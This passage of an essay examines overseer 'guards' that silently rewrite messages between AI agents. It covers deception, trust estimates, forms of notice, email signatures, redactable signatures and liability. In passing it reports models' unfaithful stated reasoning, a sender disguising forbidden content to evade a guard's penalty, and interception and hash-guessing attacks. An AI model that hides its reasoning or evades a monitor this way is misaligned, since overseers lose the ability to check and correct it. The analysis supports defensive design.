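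**Software may hold no beliefs.** If so, the guard can't deceive and the receiving agent can't be deceived. The guard's lack of beliefs matters little, because the argument is about the operator, who has beliefs and chose the settings. The objection is more serious for the recipient. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief if crediting it with one helps to explain and predict what it does. By that standard, a supplier's agent that reserves 500 units after reading "We will take 500 units" believes that it has an order. It may have no view about who wrote the sentence, since models' beliefs depend heavily on context. If someone at the supplier later reads the exchange and draws the same conclusion, that person is deceived, whether or not the agent was.

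**The change may be trivial.** The guard in *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (2026) translates terms between agents, so that one agent's "Client_ID" reaches a database agent as "customer_uuid". It would be odd to call this deception. Premise 1 is better read as a claim about the sender's meaning than about its exact wording, and on that reading a harmless change of vocabulary doesn't misrepresent the sender.

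The same guard also rewrites adversarial messages in a neutral tone. This can remove evidence, because an agent that suddenly becomes aggressive may be compromised, and a customer's angry agent may be about to cancel a contract. A guard that treats a rewrite as trivial whenever the facts stay the same would not detect this loss.

**The operator may not know about each rewrite.** An operator knows that its guard rewrites some messages but seldom knows which ones, so premise 3 may seem too strong. The philosopher Annette Barnes describes a similar case. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. Evelyn sees the fake one and reports a rabbit. Alyce couldn't know which of the two Evelyn was looking at, but on Barnes's view Alyce has still deceived her. Philosophers dispute the case. If Barnes is right, an operator can deceive a recipient without knowing about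 each rewrite, though it still needs the right sort of intention. Changes that the operator didn't ask for, such as a masking model dropping "probably" by accident, are closer to ordinary mistakes.

### One company or two

Sender and recipient may also serve the same principal. In the hospital system, one organisation runs the analyst, the planner and the guard, so it can decide what its own software reads, much as it can decide which staff see patient records. Grotius allowed something like this when he wrote that a person with an absolute right over another's rights doesn't lie by telling them something false for private advantage or the public good. This rule is fairly reasonable for a company's own programs, though alarming when applied to people.

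So it is hard to say that the hospital wrongs its planner by masking messages silently. The hospital can still harm itself, because a silent mask may keep the planner from applying its stop rule. Silent rewriting can also deceive people in the ordinary sense, for example if a company's security team sets it up and the purchasing team relies on the messages without knowing about it.

When the parties are rivals, the supplier hasn't handed over any of its rights, and it has to decide how far to trust the other side. Its main evidence is what the other side writes, and a silent rewrite tampers with that evidence. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes a long line of systems in which agents estimate a counterpart's reliability from past dealings and use the estimate to choose partners.

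The best defence of a silent rewrite in this setting is that the supplier cares about the buyer's company, not its software. If the company runs the guard and stands by whatever the guard sends, then "We will take 500 units" is the company's position, and it hardly matters which program wrote the sentence. Businesses send letters that one person drafted and another signed, and few people object.

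I think this defence succeeds only if the company accepts the firm offer as its own. If the supplier reserves the stock and the buyer then says that its guard wrote that part, the supplier was misled about what it cared about most. Who is responsible for the loss is partly a legal question. The defence is even weaker for a guard run by a marketplace, because neither company chose the words or agreed to stand by them.

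### What a silent repair hides

Silent rewriting can do practical harm even when every delivered message is fine. Suppose one sender in ten is compromised. A compromised sender writes a bad message half the time, and an uncompromised sender does so by mistake 2% of the time. The guard repairs every bad message, and a recipient has received five clean messages from one sender.

A recipient that knows nothing of the guard assumes that the sender wrote what arrived. A compromised sender would write five clean messages in a row with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031, and a sound one with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting odds:

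> P(compromised) = (0.1 × 0.031) / (0.1 × 0.031 + 0.9 × 0.904) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

A recipient that knows the guard repairs everything reasons differently. Five clean deliveries were certain whichever kind of sender it was, so they are no evidence at all:

> P(compromised) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1, or 10%

A third recipient learns that the guard repaired three of the five. There are ways to pick three messages out of five in ten different combinations, so a compromised sender produces this pattern with probability 10 × 0.5³ × 0.5² = 0.3125. For a sound sender it is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.000077. Then

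> P(compromised) = (0.1 × 0.3125) / (0.1 × 0.3125 + 0.9 × 0.000077) ≈ 0.998, or 99.8%

All three recipients see the same five messages. The uninformed one is also wrong on average, expecting about four of every 1,000 such senders to be compromised when about 100 are.

The next table shows what a fully informed recipient would conclude, and how likely the sender's next message is to be bad before the guard acts on it. The uninformed recipient is always in the top row.

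| Repairs among five messages | Chance the sender is compromised | Chance its next draft is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |

The recipient doesn't need to know about a rewrite as long as the guard catches and repairs every later bad message too. But the risk the rewrite hides matters when a bad message gets past the guard, when the sender uses a channel the guard doesn't cover, or when the recipient gives the sender access to something valuable because the sender's record looks spotless.

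The example also assumes that the guard never alters a good message. If it needlessly rewrote one good message in ten, the chance of compromise after three repairs out of five would be about 75% instead of 99.8%. Telling recipients about repairs could therefore damage the reputation of honest senders if the guard rewrites good messages.

Real systems keep records of this kind. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each agent keeps Bayesian ratings of its peers, based on its own experience and other agents' reports. An inflated rating could therefore spread to agents that have never dealt with the sender.

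*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores an agent in each subject area by the share of its outcomes that an outside check found correct. For high-stakes decisions, it uses the lower end of a 95% confidence range, so an agent with a short record gets a low score. Five correct results out of five give 0.57, and two out of five give 0.12. If an overseer silently repairs three bad drafts out of five and the outside check is run only on the repaired versions, the sender scores 0.57 instead of 0.12.

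### How heavily agents rely on what they receive

The supplier's agent might protect itself by checking messages against what it already knows. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. One agent drafted an answer to a question, and a second agent received the draft along with all the evidence it needed to answer alone. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the draft, across five models and five question sets.

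Of 2,667 questions that the second agent could answer correctly by itself, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the draft. The highest rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, where 24 of 75 correct answers became wrong. The researchers examined 82 of these failures, and in 77 the second agent had adopted the first agent's specific wrong answer.

In one case the question was which of two film directors came from the US. DeepSeek V3.2 had evidence that one was born in Hong Kong and the other in Connecticut. It remarked that its teammate "oddly picks" the one born in Hong Kong and then gave the same answer "for consistency".

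Another part of the experiment was in effect a silent rewrite. A separate model reversed the conclusion of a draft and adjusted the reasoning to match, and the second agent received the result as its teammate's work. These are the results on questions that require linking several facts:

| | No draft | Original draft | Rewritten draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate was wrong, rewrite corrected it | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
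| Teammate was right, rewrite corrupted it | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

A good silent rewrite helped a great deal, but a bad one did more damage than sending nothing. The editing model was told whether the original answer was right, which a guard usually has to work out.

A rewrite that leaves over 90% of the words unchanged can still change what some recipients conclude. When the editor changed only the final answer and at most one sentence, GPT-4o-mini switched from right to wrong on 12 of 48 questions in one set and DeepSeek on 13 of 51, but Kimi switched on only 3 of 49. On database queries, the three models together switched on 1 of 113.

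A result from Gong and colleagues counts against the deception argument. They presented the same wrong drafts as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. GPT-4o-mini abandoned its correct answer on 17, 16 and 18 of 64 questions respectively. If the named source makes so little difference, a false belief about who wrote a message may not be what misleads the recipient. However, the questions had checkable answers and complete evidence, and nobody has run the same test on offers, where the speaker's identity matters more.

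A message's source seems to matter more to agents that can see the sender's track record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could identify the most reliable of four peers from the history of their dealings with them. Most models succeeded more than 90% of the time on a broad test of knowledge. On harder science questions, leading models stayed above 85%, but small models reached only 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. A capable recipient can evidently learn whom to trust from past messages, which makes it more vulnerable if a guard has silently corrected those messages.

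## What notice of a change can say, and to whom

A recipient can take a guard's changes into account only if it learns about them. But a notice that reveals too much can undo the guard's work. The table lists five forms of notice, from least to most revealing, for a guard that masked the rival's price in the buyer's message.

| Form of notice | What the supplier's agent learns |
|---|---|
| Standing policy | A guard may alter messages from this company |
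| Flag on the message | A guard altered this message |
| Marker at the changed place | The change is in "another bidder is at [REMOVED]" |
| Reason | The guard removed a price under a rule on confidential bids |
| Full original | The rival bid $11.50 |

A standing policy takes almost no effort to provide and reveals no secret, but the supplier can't tell which messages it applies to. If the guard alters one message in 200, a supplier that asks for confirmation of every offer wastes 199 of every 200 requests. The policy is more useful to the buyer's agent, which can leave out forbidden content from the start. If a marketplace runs the guard, the buyer's company can also read the policy and decide whether to trade there.

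If the guard flags the messages it changes, the supplier can limit its questions to those messages, the buyer's agent can check what was sent under its name, and the company can count how often its guard intervenes. An unflagged message is reassuring only if the guard flags every change. The flag belongs in a separate field that the sender can't write to, because a compromised agent could type "checked and unaltered" into the message itself.

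A marker shows the supplier that the change was in the clause about the rival and not in the offer, provided that ordinary code copied the rest of the message. The buyer's agent can also quickly see whether its own terms are unchanged. Markers suit masking and deletion, but when a guard has written a whole new text, it has no single place to mark.

Giving the reason for a change helps the sender most, since the sender can then write an acceptable message next time. The reason also lets the recipient distinguish routine masking of private data from the removal of a planted command, and lets the principal notice when a rule is being triggered by harmless messages.

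Only the full original message lets someone check everything the guard did. The buyer's company needs it to settle a dispute about the word "probably", but showing it to the supplier would reveal the $11.50. An operator can therefore give a flag to the supplier, the reason to the buyer's agent, and the original to the buyer's company.

### Telling the sender

CrowdStrike, a security company, offers a browser extension that replaces sensitive data in what employees type to chatbots. The employee then reads in a banner that sensitive or harmful parts of the text were changed under company policy before the chatbot's provider received it. The banner includes a request ID that the employee can give to the support team. An administrator can reword the banner or turn it off.

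The banner doesn't show what changed, though the employee may find out anyway. In CrowdStrike's example, someone asks ChatGPT "Do you know the Muffin Man?" and the extension replaces the name with a placeholder. When the answer arrives, ChatGPT replaces the question on the screen with the altered version. Other sites may behave differently, and CrowdStrike doesn't control what they display. Its documentation mentions no separate notice to the chatbot's provider, whose only sign of the change is the placeholder.

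OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3, an image generator, did nearly the reverse. A language model rewrote each prompt, partly for safety and partly to add detail, and the interface returned the new wording in a field named "revised_prompt". The developer's program already had the original, so it could compare the two. But the field included no reasons for the changes, so the developer had to guess whether the model had removed a phrase for safety or for style.

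Neither system had to hide the original from the person who wrote it. A guard that is preventing a leak can also notify the sender without giving away the secret, because the sender, here the buyer's agent, already knows the $11.50. If the guard returned "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March", the agent could immediately object that it had made no firm offer.

Notice to the sender, however, is most useful before delivery, when it is almost the same as sending the message back. DALL-E 3 returned the revised prompt along with the finished image, too late for the developer to stop the revised prompt from being used. A developer can easily generate another image, but the buyer's company can't easily withdraw an offer that the supplier has accepted.

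### Keeping the record with the message

AG2 Classic prints each violation to the operator's console, where the recipient never sees it. The maintainer of retire.js, a program that scans websites for vulnerable software, recently fixed a similar problem. One option turns off a security check on the connection that supplies the program's vulnerability database. Reports used to be identical with or without the check, so a reader couldn't tell that the database might be unreliable. The maintainer made the report files state that the check was off, but didn't add this to the console, because the person there had chosen the option and already knew.

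Langfuse, a tool for monitoring AI applications, made a comparable change to its built-in agent. The agent's records now show whether a person approved a tool call, the conversation authorised it or a policy approved it automatically. Neither project changed what its software permits. Similarly, operators who disagree about whether a guard should rewrite messages can still agree that a rewritten message should carry a record of the change. If the only record is in the operator's log, the supplier has to know that something happened before it can ask to see the record.

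### Altered content on the web

Internet engineers argued about much the same problem around 2001, when some of them proposed Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES), programs inside the network that would scan, translate or otherwise change content on its way between a website and its reader. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design, responded with *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services* (Floyd and Daigle, 2002, RFC 3238). It required either the publisher or the reader to explicitly authorise each service.

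Floyd and Daigle considered this consent necessary but insufficient, since the other end might not know that the service existed. They also wanted the system to help publishers and readers detect inappropriate changes, and said it must not prevent readers from getting an unmodified version if one was available from the publisher.

Floyd and Daigle use an example to show why a publisher should be notified even about a service that the reader requested. A reader asks for a paper on computer viruses by the security researcher Steve Bellovin, and a virus scanner flags the file as infected. Bellovin may have passed on a virus by accident or on purpose. The scanner may have mistaken a discussion of viruses for a real one, or an attacker may have rigged it to reject everything Bellovin writes. The reader can do little to tell which of these happened, and Bellovin has the strongest incentive to discover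 a faulty or rigged scanner. The buyer's agent is in Bellovin's position. It is the party most likely to notice a missing "probably", but only if someone shows it the delivered text.

Two years later, *Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Entities and End Points Communication* (RFC 3897; Barbir, 2004) turned these principles into technical requirements. Each OPES system must add an entry to a trace that travels with the message. The entry identifies the system and leads to its privacy policy and the party responsible for enforcing it. It doesn't have to explain what the system did. Barbir compares a good trace to a trouble ticket with an address printed on it, which the reader can forward to an administrator who knows how to decode it. CrowdStrike's request ID works the same way.

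Barbir also requires a bypass, a request to skip some or all services. A system must honour it if unmodified content is available, but contracts help to determine what counts as available. If a company has hired a provider to scan every email attachment, for example, the provider can ignore an employee's request to skip the scan. An agent's guard could similarly let the supplier bypass an optional step that softens the tone of messages, but not the mask on the $11.50.

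HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, has simpler signals. Under its current rules (RFC 9110), a proxy that alters the content of a successful response can change the status code from 200, "OK", to 203, "Non-Authoritative Information". A publisher can also attach the directive "no-transform", which forbids proxies from altering the content. *203 Non-Authoritative Information* points out a practical flaw in the 203 code: it overwrites the original code, so the recipient can't see what that was.

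An older signal, warning 214 ("Transformation Applied"), avoided this problem because a proxy could add it to a response with any status code. Earlier versions of HTTP required it for certain changes. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) removed all such warnings because few programs generated them or showed them to users. Evidently, a notice in a sound format can fail if no software acts on it.

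### Email signatures and the mailing list problem

Email has gone further, because its engineers needed to distinguish a legitimate edit from a forgery. Under DKIM, the current signature system, the sender's mail server computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and signs the hash with a private key. The recipient's server finds the matching public key in the sender's domain records and checks the signature. When a mailing list adds a footer or a subject-line tag, the hash no longer matches and the signature fails, so a legitimate edit looks like a forgery.

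ARC (RFC 8617), an experimental protocol from 2019, tried to solve this by having each intermediary record whether the message was authentic on arrival and sign that record. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, explain why this wasn't enough. A recipient could learn who had handled the message and that it had been changed, but not what the change was, so it had to decide whether to trust each intermediary. Nobody managed to build a reputation system that worked across the internet, and early users fell back on lists of approved intermediaries.

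Adams and Levine want the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, to mark ARC as historic. Their proposal reached a second version in October 2026 and is still a draft. In early 2026, a participant on the relevant mailing list, signing as Seth, objected that ARC was clearly in use and that a successor should retire it.

DKIM2 is the intended successor. In the draft by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, an intermediary that changes a message adds new hashes, its own signature and a "recipe" for undoing the change. Suppose the buyer's message went out as an email of three lines, and a guard masked the price in the last line. The recipe for the body would be:

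> [{"c": [1, 2]}, {"d": ["another bidder is at $11.50."]}]

The "c" step copies lines 1 and 2 of the delivered message, and the "d" step supplies the old third line. The recipient's server follows the recipe, hashes the result and compares it with the hash the sender signed. If they match, the server has recovered the exact original and can identify what the guard changed.

This works very well for a mailing list footer, but here the supplier can use the recipe to recover the price that the guard removed. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) discusses this conflict for systems that remove credit card numbers and health information. It recommends that such systems default to a "null recipe", which declares that nobody can restore the previous body from the message. It also asks recipients not to treat a null recipe as suspicious when it comes from a known security service.

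With a null recipe, the recipient can no longer check the original body, so the message can't count as fully verified. Clayton and colleagues expect intermediaries to use null recipes only when they have a contract with the next recipient. They allow null recipes for the body of an email but not for signed header fields such as the subject and the sender's address.

A null recipe may also reveal what the guard removed, because the message still carries the hash of the original body. The supplier could replace the placeholder with every price from $0.01 to $20.00 and compute the hash of each version. A laptop can test those 2,000 guesses in well under a second, and the matching hash would reveal the $11.50. The attack works only if the rest of the text is unchanged, so masking that changes the least is the most exposed. A sender could prevent the attack by including a long random string in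 the original, which the guard would remove along with the price, because the supplier would then have to guess the string as well.

DKIM2 isn't yet a standard. Version 9 of the main draft appeared on 1 November 2026 and remains with an IETF working group. Earlier versions let a sender attach a "donotmodify" request, much like HTTP's "no-transform", but the editors removed it in version 7. Herr's guidance, last updated in September, still recommends the request for messages such as receipts because it follows version 6. Support for undoing changes to the body may not become universal. *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026), a separate proposal, makes body recipes optional so that existing mail servers can adopt the rest more easily.

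### Signatures for agents

An agent system could combine these ideas as follows:

1. The buyer's software adds a random string to the agent's message, computes the hash of the whole and signs it.
2. The guard changes the message and removes the random string. It writes a record containing the hashes of both versions, the rule it applied and the time.
3. The guard signs the new text and the record with its own key, which serves as a countersignature, and sends both to the supplier.
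4. The guard stores the original and the random string where the buyer's company or an agreed auditor can retrieve them.

The supplier can then verify that the buyer's agent signed a message and which guard changed it. In a dispute, the auditor can retrieve the original and check it against the signed hash, so the guard can't later substitute a different original.

This design doesn't show that the guard described its change honestly. The record might list only a masked price when the guard had also changed "can probably" to "will", and the supplier couldn't tell. Herr warns that an email intermediary working with an attacker can similarly construct a consistent but misleading history for a message. So even with a perfect chain of signatures, the recipient must still decide how far to trust each signer.

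The buyer's software could reduce this problem by signing each clause separately. It would give each clause c its own random string r and sign the list of hashes

> h₁ = H(r₁, c₁), h₂ = H(r₂, c₂), …

where H is the hash function. To hide the rival's bid, the guard would withhold that clause and its random string but leave its hash in the list. The supplier could verify that every remaining clause was exactly what the buyer's agent signed, and that one clause was missing. Changing "can probably" to "will" would break the match. Cryptographers call this a redactable signature. It lets a guard mask a message but not silently reword it. The buyer's software would have to keep each condition in the same clause as its promise, or the guard could remove "if you deliver by 1 March" and leave the promise standing.

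Signatures are valuable partly because a message between companies can pass through several intermediaries. Encryption protects the message in transit between them, but a gateway that decrypts it for routing can also read and change it. Lun, Kolte and colleagues simulated an attacker in this position in *MIRROR* (October 2026). Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on every programming task in one common agent framework.

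MIRROR protects messages without signatures by sending each one over several routes. With five routes, three carry the full text and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The recipient accepts a text only if its hash matches the one delivered by more than half of the routes. An attacker who controls one or two routes is outvoted, and in the tests the success rate of such attacks fell to zero. An attacker who controls three wins the vote and succeeds every time. The tests confirmed what the design implies, but all five routes shared one underlying system, so they couldn't show whether real routes fail independently. If a single provider ran three of the five, an attacker could win the vote by compromising that provider alone.

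MIRROR can't distinguish an authorised guard from an attacker. The other routes would outvote a guard that changed the message on only one. If the guard rewrote the message before the sender's software copied it to the five routes, MIRROR wouldn't detect the change, because every route would carry the same altered text. It could keep attackers from changing the guard's version, but it couldn't notify the supplier that there was an earlier one.

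Lun and colleagues regard signatures as the stronger protection where companies can manage the keys. MIRROR is for systems where issuing, storing and replacing keys is too much work. They also note that protection against tampering could help malicious agents resist inspection or intervention. A guard's operator therefore needs to control the point where messages leave the sender, or require recipients to reject any message the guard hasn't countersigned.

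### Objections to giving notice

The notice itself may reveal the secret. A marker reading "[RIVAL'S BID REMOVED]" discloses that there is a rival, which may be more useful to the supplier than the exact price. Even a bare flag could reveal this if the supplier knows that the guard enforces only one rule. The operator can use the same flag for every type of change, including harmless corrections, and give the reason only to the sender and the principal. When the recipient must not know that a message was changed, the operator can still give the recipient a standing policy, while an auditor whom both sides trust receives the full record.

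An attacker can also use notice to learn how to get past the guard. Floyd and Daigle accepted this risk for virus scanners, arguing that attackers would study the scanners anyway. The argument is weaker for agents, which can send thousands of test messages. Suppose a guard alters any offer above a confidential limit, which is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024. If an attacker learns each time whether the guard intervened, it can halve the range with every message and find the limit in ten messages.

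Staying silent about a change protects less than it seems to, because an attacker that controls both the sender and the recipient can compare the message sent with the message received. Silence helps more when the attacker controls only the sender. The guard could then flag the change to the recipient immediately and tell the sender the reason later, perhaps at the end of the day. Delaying the recipient's flag would be a mistake, because the supplier might reserve 500 units before learning that the guard had altered the offer.

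A flag may also make people distrust a message for no good reason. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered people's belief in them and willingness to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines false. Readers had assumed that an AI wrote the whole headline without supervision. This suggests that a notice should specify how much the guard changed, because a recipient that sees only "altered by AI" may assume the guard changed more than it did.

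The share of messages that carry the label may matter too. In an earlier study of Airbnb profiles, *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues found that people distrusted hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. A guard that flags one message in 200 creates such a mixture. Some distrust is warranted, though, because a history of repairs is evidence about the sender, as the Bayesian example showed.

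Other results suggest the opposite problem, that recipients may ignore the notice. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because a reader can judge an argument on its merits but has to take a headline largely on trust. An offer is more like a headline. None of these studies tested a notice that a guard had altered someone else's message.

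Agents may ignore notices as well. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, labelling a wrong draft as the output of an unverified tool made little difference to one model, and the hospital planner continued its job despite the masked text. However, an operator doesn't have to rely on an agent's judgment. The supplier's software could read the flag and block the stock reservation until the buyer had confirmed the offer. HTTP's warnings had no such consequence, which probably made them easier to ignore.

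### The European Union's labelling rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. Providers got a few extra months to meet this marking duty for systems already on the market. The duty doesn't cover systems that assist with standard editing, or that "do not substantially alter" the input or its meaning.

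A guard that only corrects the format of a date would clearly fit this exception. Masking the $11.50 is harder to classify, since it removes a fact but leaves the offer intact. Replacing "We can probably take 500 units" with "We will take 500 units" alters few words but substantially changes the meaning, so the exception would be hard to invoke.

Even where the duty applies, the supplier would learn little from the mark. It identifies text as the product of AI, which was already true of the buyer's original message, and it doesn't have to mention a guard. Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI to disclose AI-generated or altered text, but only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, so the rule doesn't cover a private negotiation. A supplier that wants to know when a guard has changed an offer would have to make notice a condition of doing business.

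## Who answers for a rewritten message

Suppose the supplier isn't told that an overseer rewrote the buyer's message. It accepts "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March" and sets the stock aside. A week later, the buyer's finance department rejects the order. When the supplier asks who is responsible, it could mean who caused the loss, who can explain it, or who has to pay for it. These may be different parties, and silent rewriting makes each of them harder to identify.

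The loss had several causes. The buyer's agent mentioned a forbidden price, the guard dropped "probably" and "if" while removing it, the buyer's company chose a guard that rewrites, and the supplier relied on the result. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) unintentionally show in *AEGIS* how easily the wrong party gets blamed. They built 9,533 records of failed runs by teams of agents to train programs that identify the agent at fault. They took successful runs and had a language model either alter what a chosen agent read or replace what it wrote. If the run then failed, they labelled that agent as faulty. The label suits their purpose because the altered agent stands in for a defective one. But in a system with a silent guard, a program trained this way would probably read the delivered messages and blame the buyer's agent for the firm offer. The researchers knew where each error came from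 because they had a record of every one they planted.

Neither company has a record of the guard's change, because each agent's history shows only what that agent wrote or read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the logs across organisations. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), standard designs also give a recipient no way to check a message against what the sender meant. The guard's operator may therefore be the only party that can explain what happened, and it may also have the most to lose by doing so.

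Even the operator may be unable to explain why the guard rewrote a message. The law professor David Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, separates a record of what an agent did from a record of why it did it. Software companies have nearly solved the problem of keeping the first. The second may not exist, since a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. Hoffman cites Anthropic's finding that when planted hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. So a log can prove that the guard changed "can probably" to "will", but a model asked why might just invent a plausible reason.

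A program can't pay, because it has no money. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a case in which Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as a tool. The buyer's company would probably also fail if it tried to blame its guard.

### What the sender's history shows

When a guard silently repairs a message, the sender loses a chance to learn from the mistake. The buyer's agent will mention the next rival's price too, because its history contains no sign that it shouldn't.

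Some frameworks also change the conversation history. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can use the guards in Amazon's Bedrock service. According to Strands Agents' *Guardrails*, when one of these guards blocks a user's input, the toolkit overwrites that input in the history by default. Otherwise, the blocked text would stay in the history and cause the guard to block follow-up questions too. Developers can choose the replacement message. They can also set the toolkit to overwrite the model's output, which it doesn't do by default.

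If the "user" is another agent, the recipient's history contains a placeholder while the sender's contains the original message. With the output setting on, the sender's history changes too, so a placeholder would replace the offer in the buyer's agent's history. The developer's program can detect that a guard intervened, but the agent plans its next message from the history.

Human reviewers can cause the same kind of mismatch. LangChain, another toolkit, can pause an agent before it uses a tool and let a reviewer approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer the agent directly. The documentation's example of an edit is changing the recipient of an email. In the JavaScript version, the reviewer can also change which tool the agent uses. If the developer's program saves only the edited action, the history will show the reviewer's choice of recipient as the agent's. Rejecting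 the action with feedback leaves a better record, because it can include the agent's proposal, the objection and the second attempt.

A mismatch between histories can be useful, however. If the supplier replies "Confirmed, 500 units", a buyer's agent whose history shows that it wrote "can probably" has a reason to object. It would have no such reason if the guard had overwritten that history to match the rewrite, as Tallam's design allows. The safest history for the sender contains both versions and labels the one the supplier received.

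### Training on repaired transcripts

Companies often train models on records of earlier work, so rewriting an agent's message without telling the agent can affect it long after the conversation ends. The effect depends on the training method.

The simplest training method teaches the sender to imitate the transcripts. If these contain the guard's versions under the sender's name, the sender learns to write as the guard does. That helps when the guard only removed a secret. But if the guard also made tentative offers firm, the sender will learn to make firm offers itself. The guard will then find nothing to change, and an auditor who compares original messages with delivered ones will see no difference, so the error will be much harder to detect.

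In reinforcement learning, a model is scored on the results of its actions, and training strengthens behaviour that scores above average and weakens behaviour that scores below it. Suppose a sender writes a faulty draft 30% of the time, the guard repairs them all, and the trainer gives one point whenever the recipient gets an acceptable message. Every draft then earns one point, so training does not discourage the faulty ones, and the sender will go on writing them.

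The trainer can fix this by deducting half a point for each repair. The average score becomes

> 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Clean drafts now score 0.15 above the average and faulty ones 0.35 below it, so training discourages the faults. The trainer can score drafts this way only if the guard logs its repairs.

The deduction has a risk of its own because it applies only to faults the guard notices. A sender could raise its score by disguising a rival's price instead of leaving it out. Hoffman makes a similar point about models' stated reasoning, which incentives can push out of the visible record. A trainer could reduce this risk by having people check a sample of the drafts the guard passed.

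A log that keeps both versions is also good training material. Kong and colleagues used their matched successful and failed runs to train models to find the faulty agent, and the models improved substantially, including on a separate set of failures the researchers hadn't generated.

### The blue-pencil problem

Contract lawyers have long argued about whether repairing bad clauses encourages people to write more of them. A typical case involves a non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival after leaving. Suppose the law allows a one-year ban and the employer writes in a ten-year one. Some courts strike out the excessive words and enforce the rest, which lawyers call blue-pencilling. Others rewrite the clause to a reasonable length, and some refuse to enforce any of it.

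The objection to repair is that it removes the employer's reason to write a fair clause. Let g be what the employer gains from the extra nine years if nobody challenges them, v the value of a fair one-year clause, and q the chance that the clause reaches a court. Compared with writing a fair clause, overreaching is worth

> (1 − q) × g if courts repair the clause
>
> (1 − q) × g − q × v if courts strike the whole clause

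The first amount is never negative. If g is $2,000, v is $10,000 and q is 20%, then on average the employer gains $1,600 by overreaching where courts repair the ban and loses $400 where they don't. Many employees never go to court, so the ten-year ban also keeps some people out of jobs they had a right to take.

Wisconsin's legislature accepted this argument when it came to non-competes. Its statute voids an unreasonable restraint entirely, including any part that would have been reasonable. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly about consumer contracts in a 2012 case involving Banco Español de Crédito. It held that national courts may not revise an unfair term, because businesses would otherwise lose a reason to avoid such terms.

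The comparison with guards needs some adjustment because a guard checks every message, so a sender gains little by overreaching on purpose. But when repairs are free, the sender has less reason to be careful. Suppose a vendor supplies the buyer's agent, which sends 10,000 messages a month, and 2% of them break a rule. If the guard quietly repairs all 200, the vendor saves nothing by spending $500 a month on better instructions and tests.

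A defender of rewriting can reply that an operator can repair a message and still penalize whoever is responsible for it. Courts that blue-pencil a clause usually leave the employer no worse off than if it had written a fair one, but an operator could charge for each repair. At $5 a repair, the vendor's 200 faults would cost it $1,000 a month, which would make the $500 a good investment. Within one company, the charge could be a mark against the team that maintains the agent. In the non-compete example, a penalty above $8,000 for each clause a court repaired would remove the employer's gain.

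This reply is sound as long as somebody reads the log and collects the penalty, and the guard is accurate, because a vendor shouldn't pay for needless changes to good messages. Some American courts repair a clause only if the employer drafted it in good faith, a compromise that an operator could copy. A guard could repair an agent's first disclosure of a bid price and send back every later one, so that occasional mistakes don't stop work but the maintainers have to deal with repeated ones.

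### Three rifles or fifty

Nineteenth-century courts had to decide who pays when the message that arrives differs from the one the sender wrote. In *Henkel v. Pape*, an English case from 1870, Pape had asked about buying as many as fifty rifles and then sent a telegram ordering three. A clerk transmitted "the" instead of "three", and Henkel shipped fifty. The court held that there was no contract for fifty, because the post office's clerks had authority to transmit only the message Pape gave them.

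Maine's highest court decided the opposite in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* in 1887. Ayer, a lumber dealer in Bangor, offered a buyer in Philadelphia 800,000 laths (thin strips of wood) at "two ten", or $2.10 per thousand. The telegraph company left out the "ten", and the buyer accepted at $2.00. Justice Emery wrote that the loss would be hard on either innocent party, but he put it on the sender, because the sender chose to use the telegraph and business would slow down if recipients couldn't rely on what they received. Ayer had to supply the laths at the lower price, and then recovered the $80 difference from the telegraph company.

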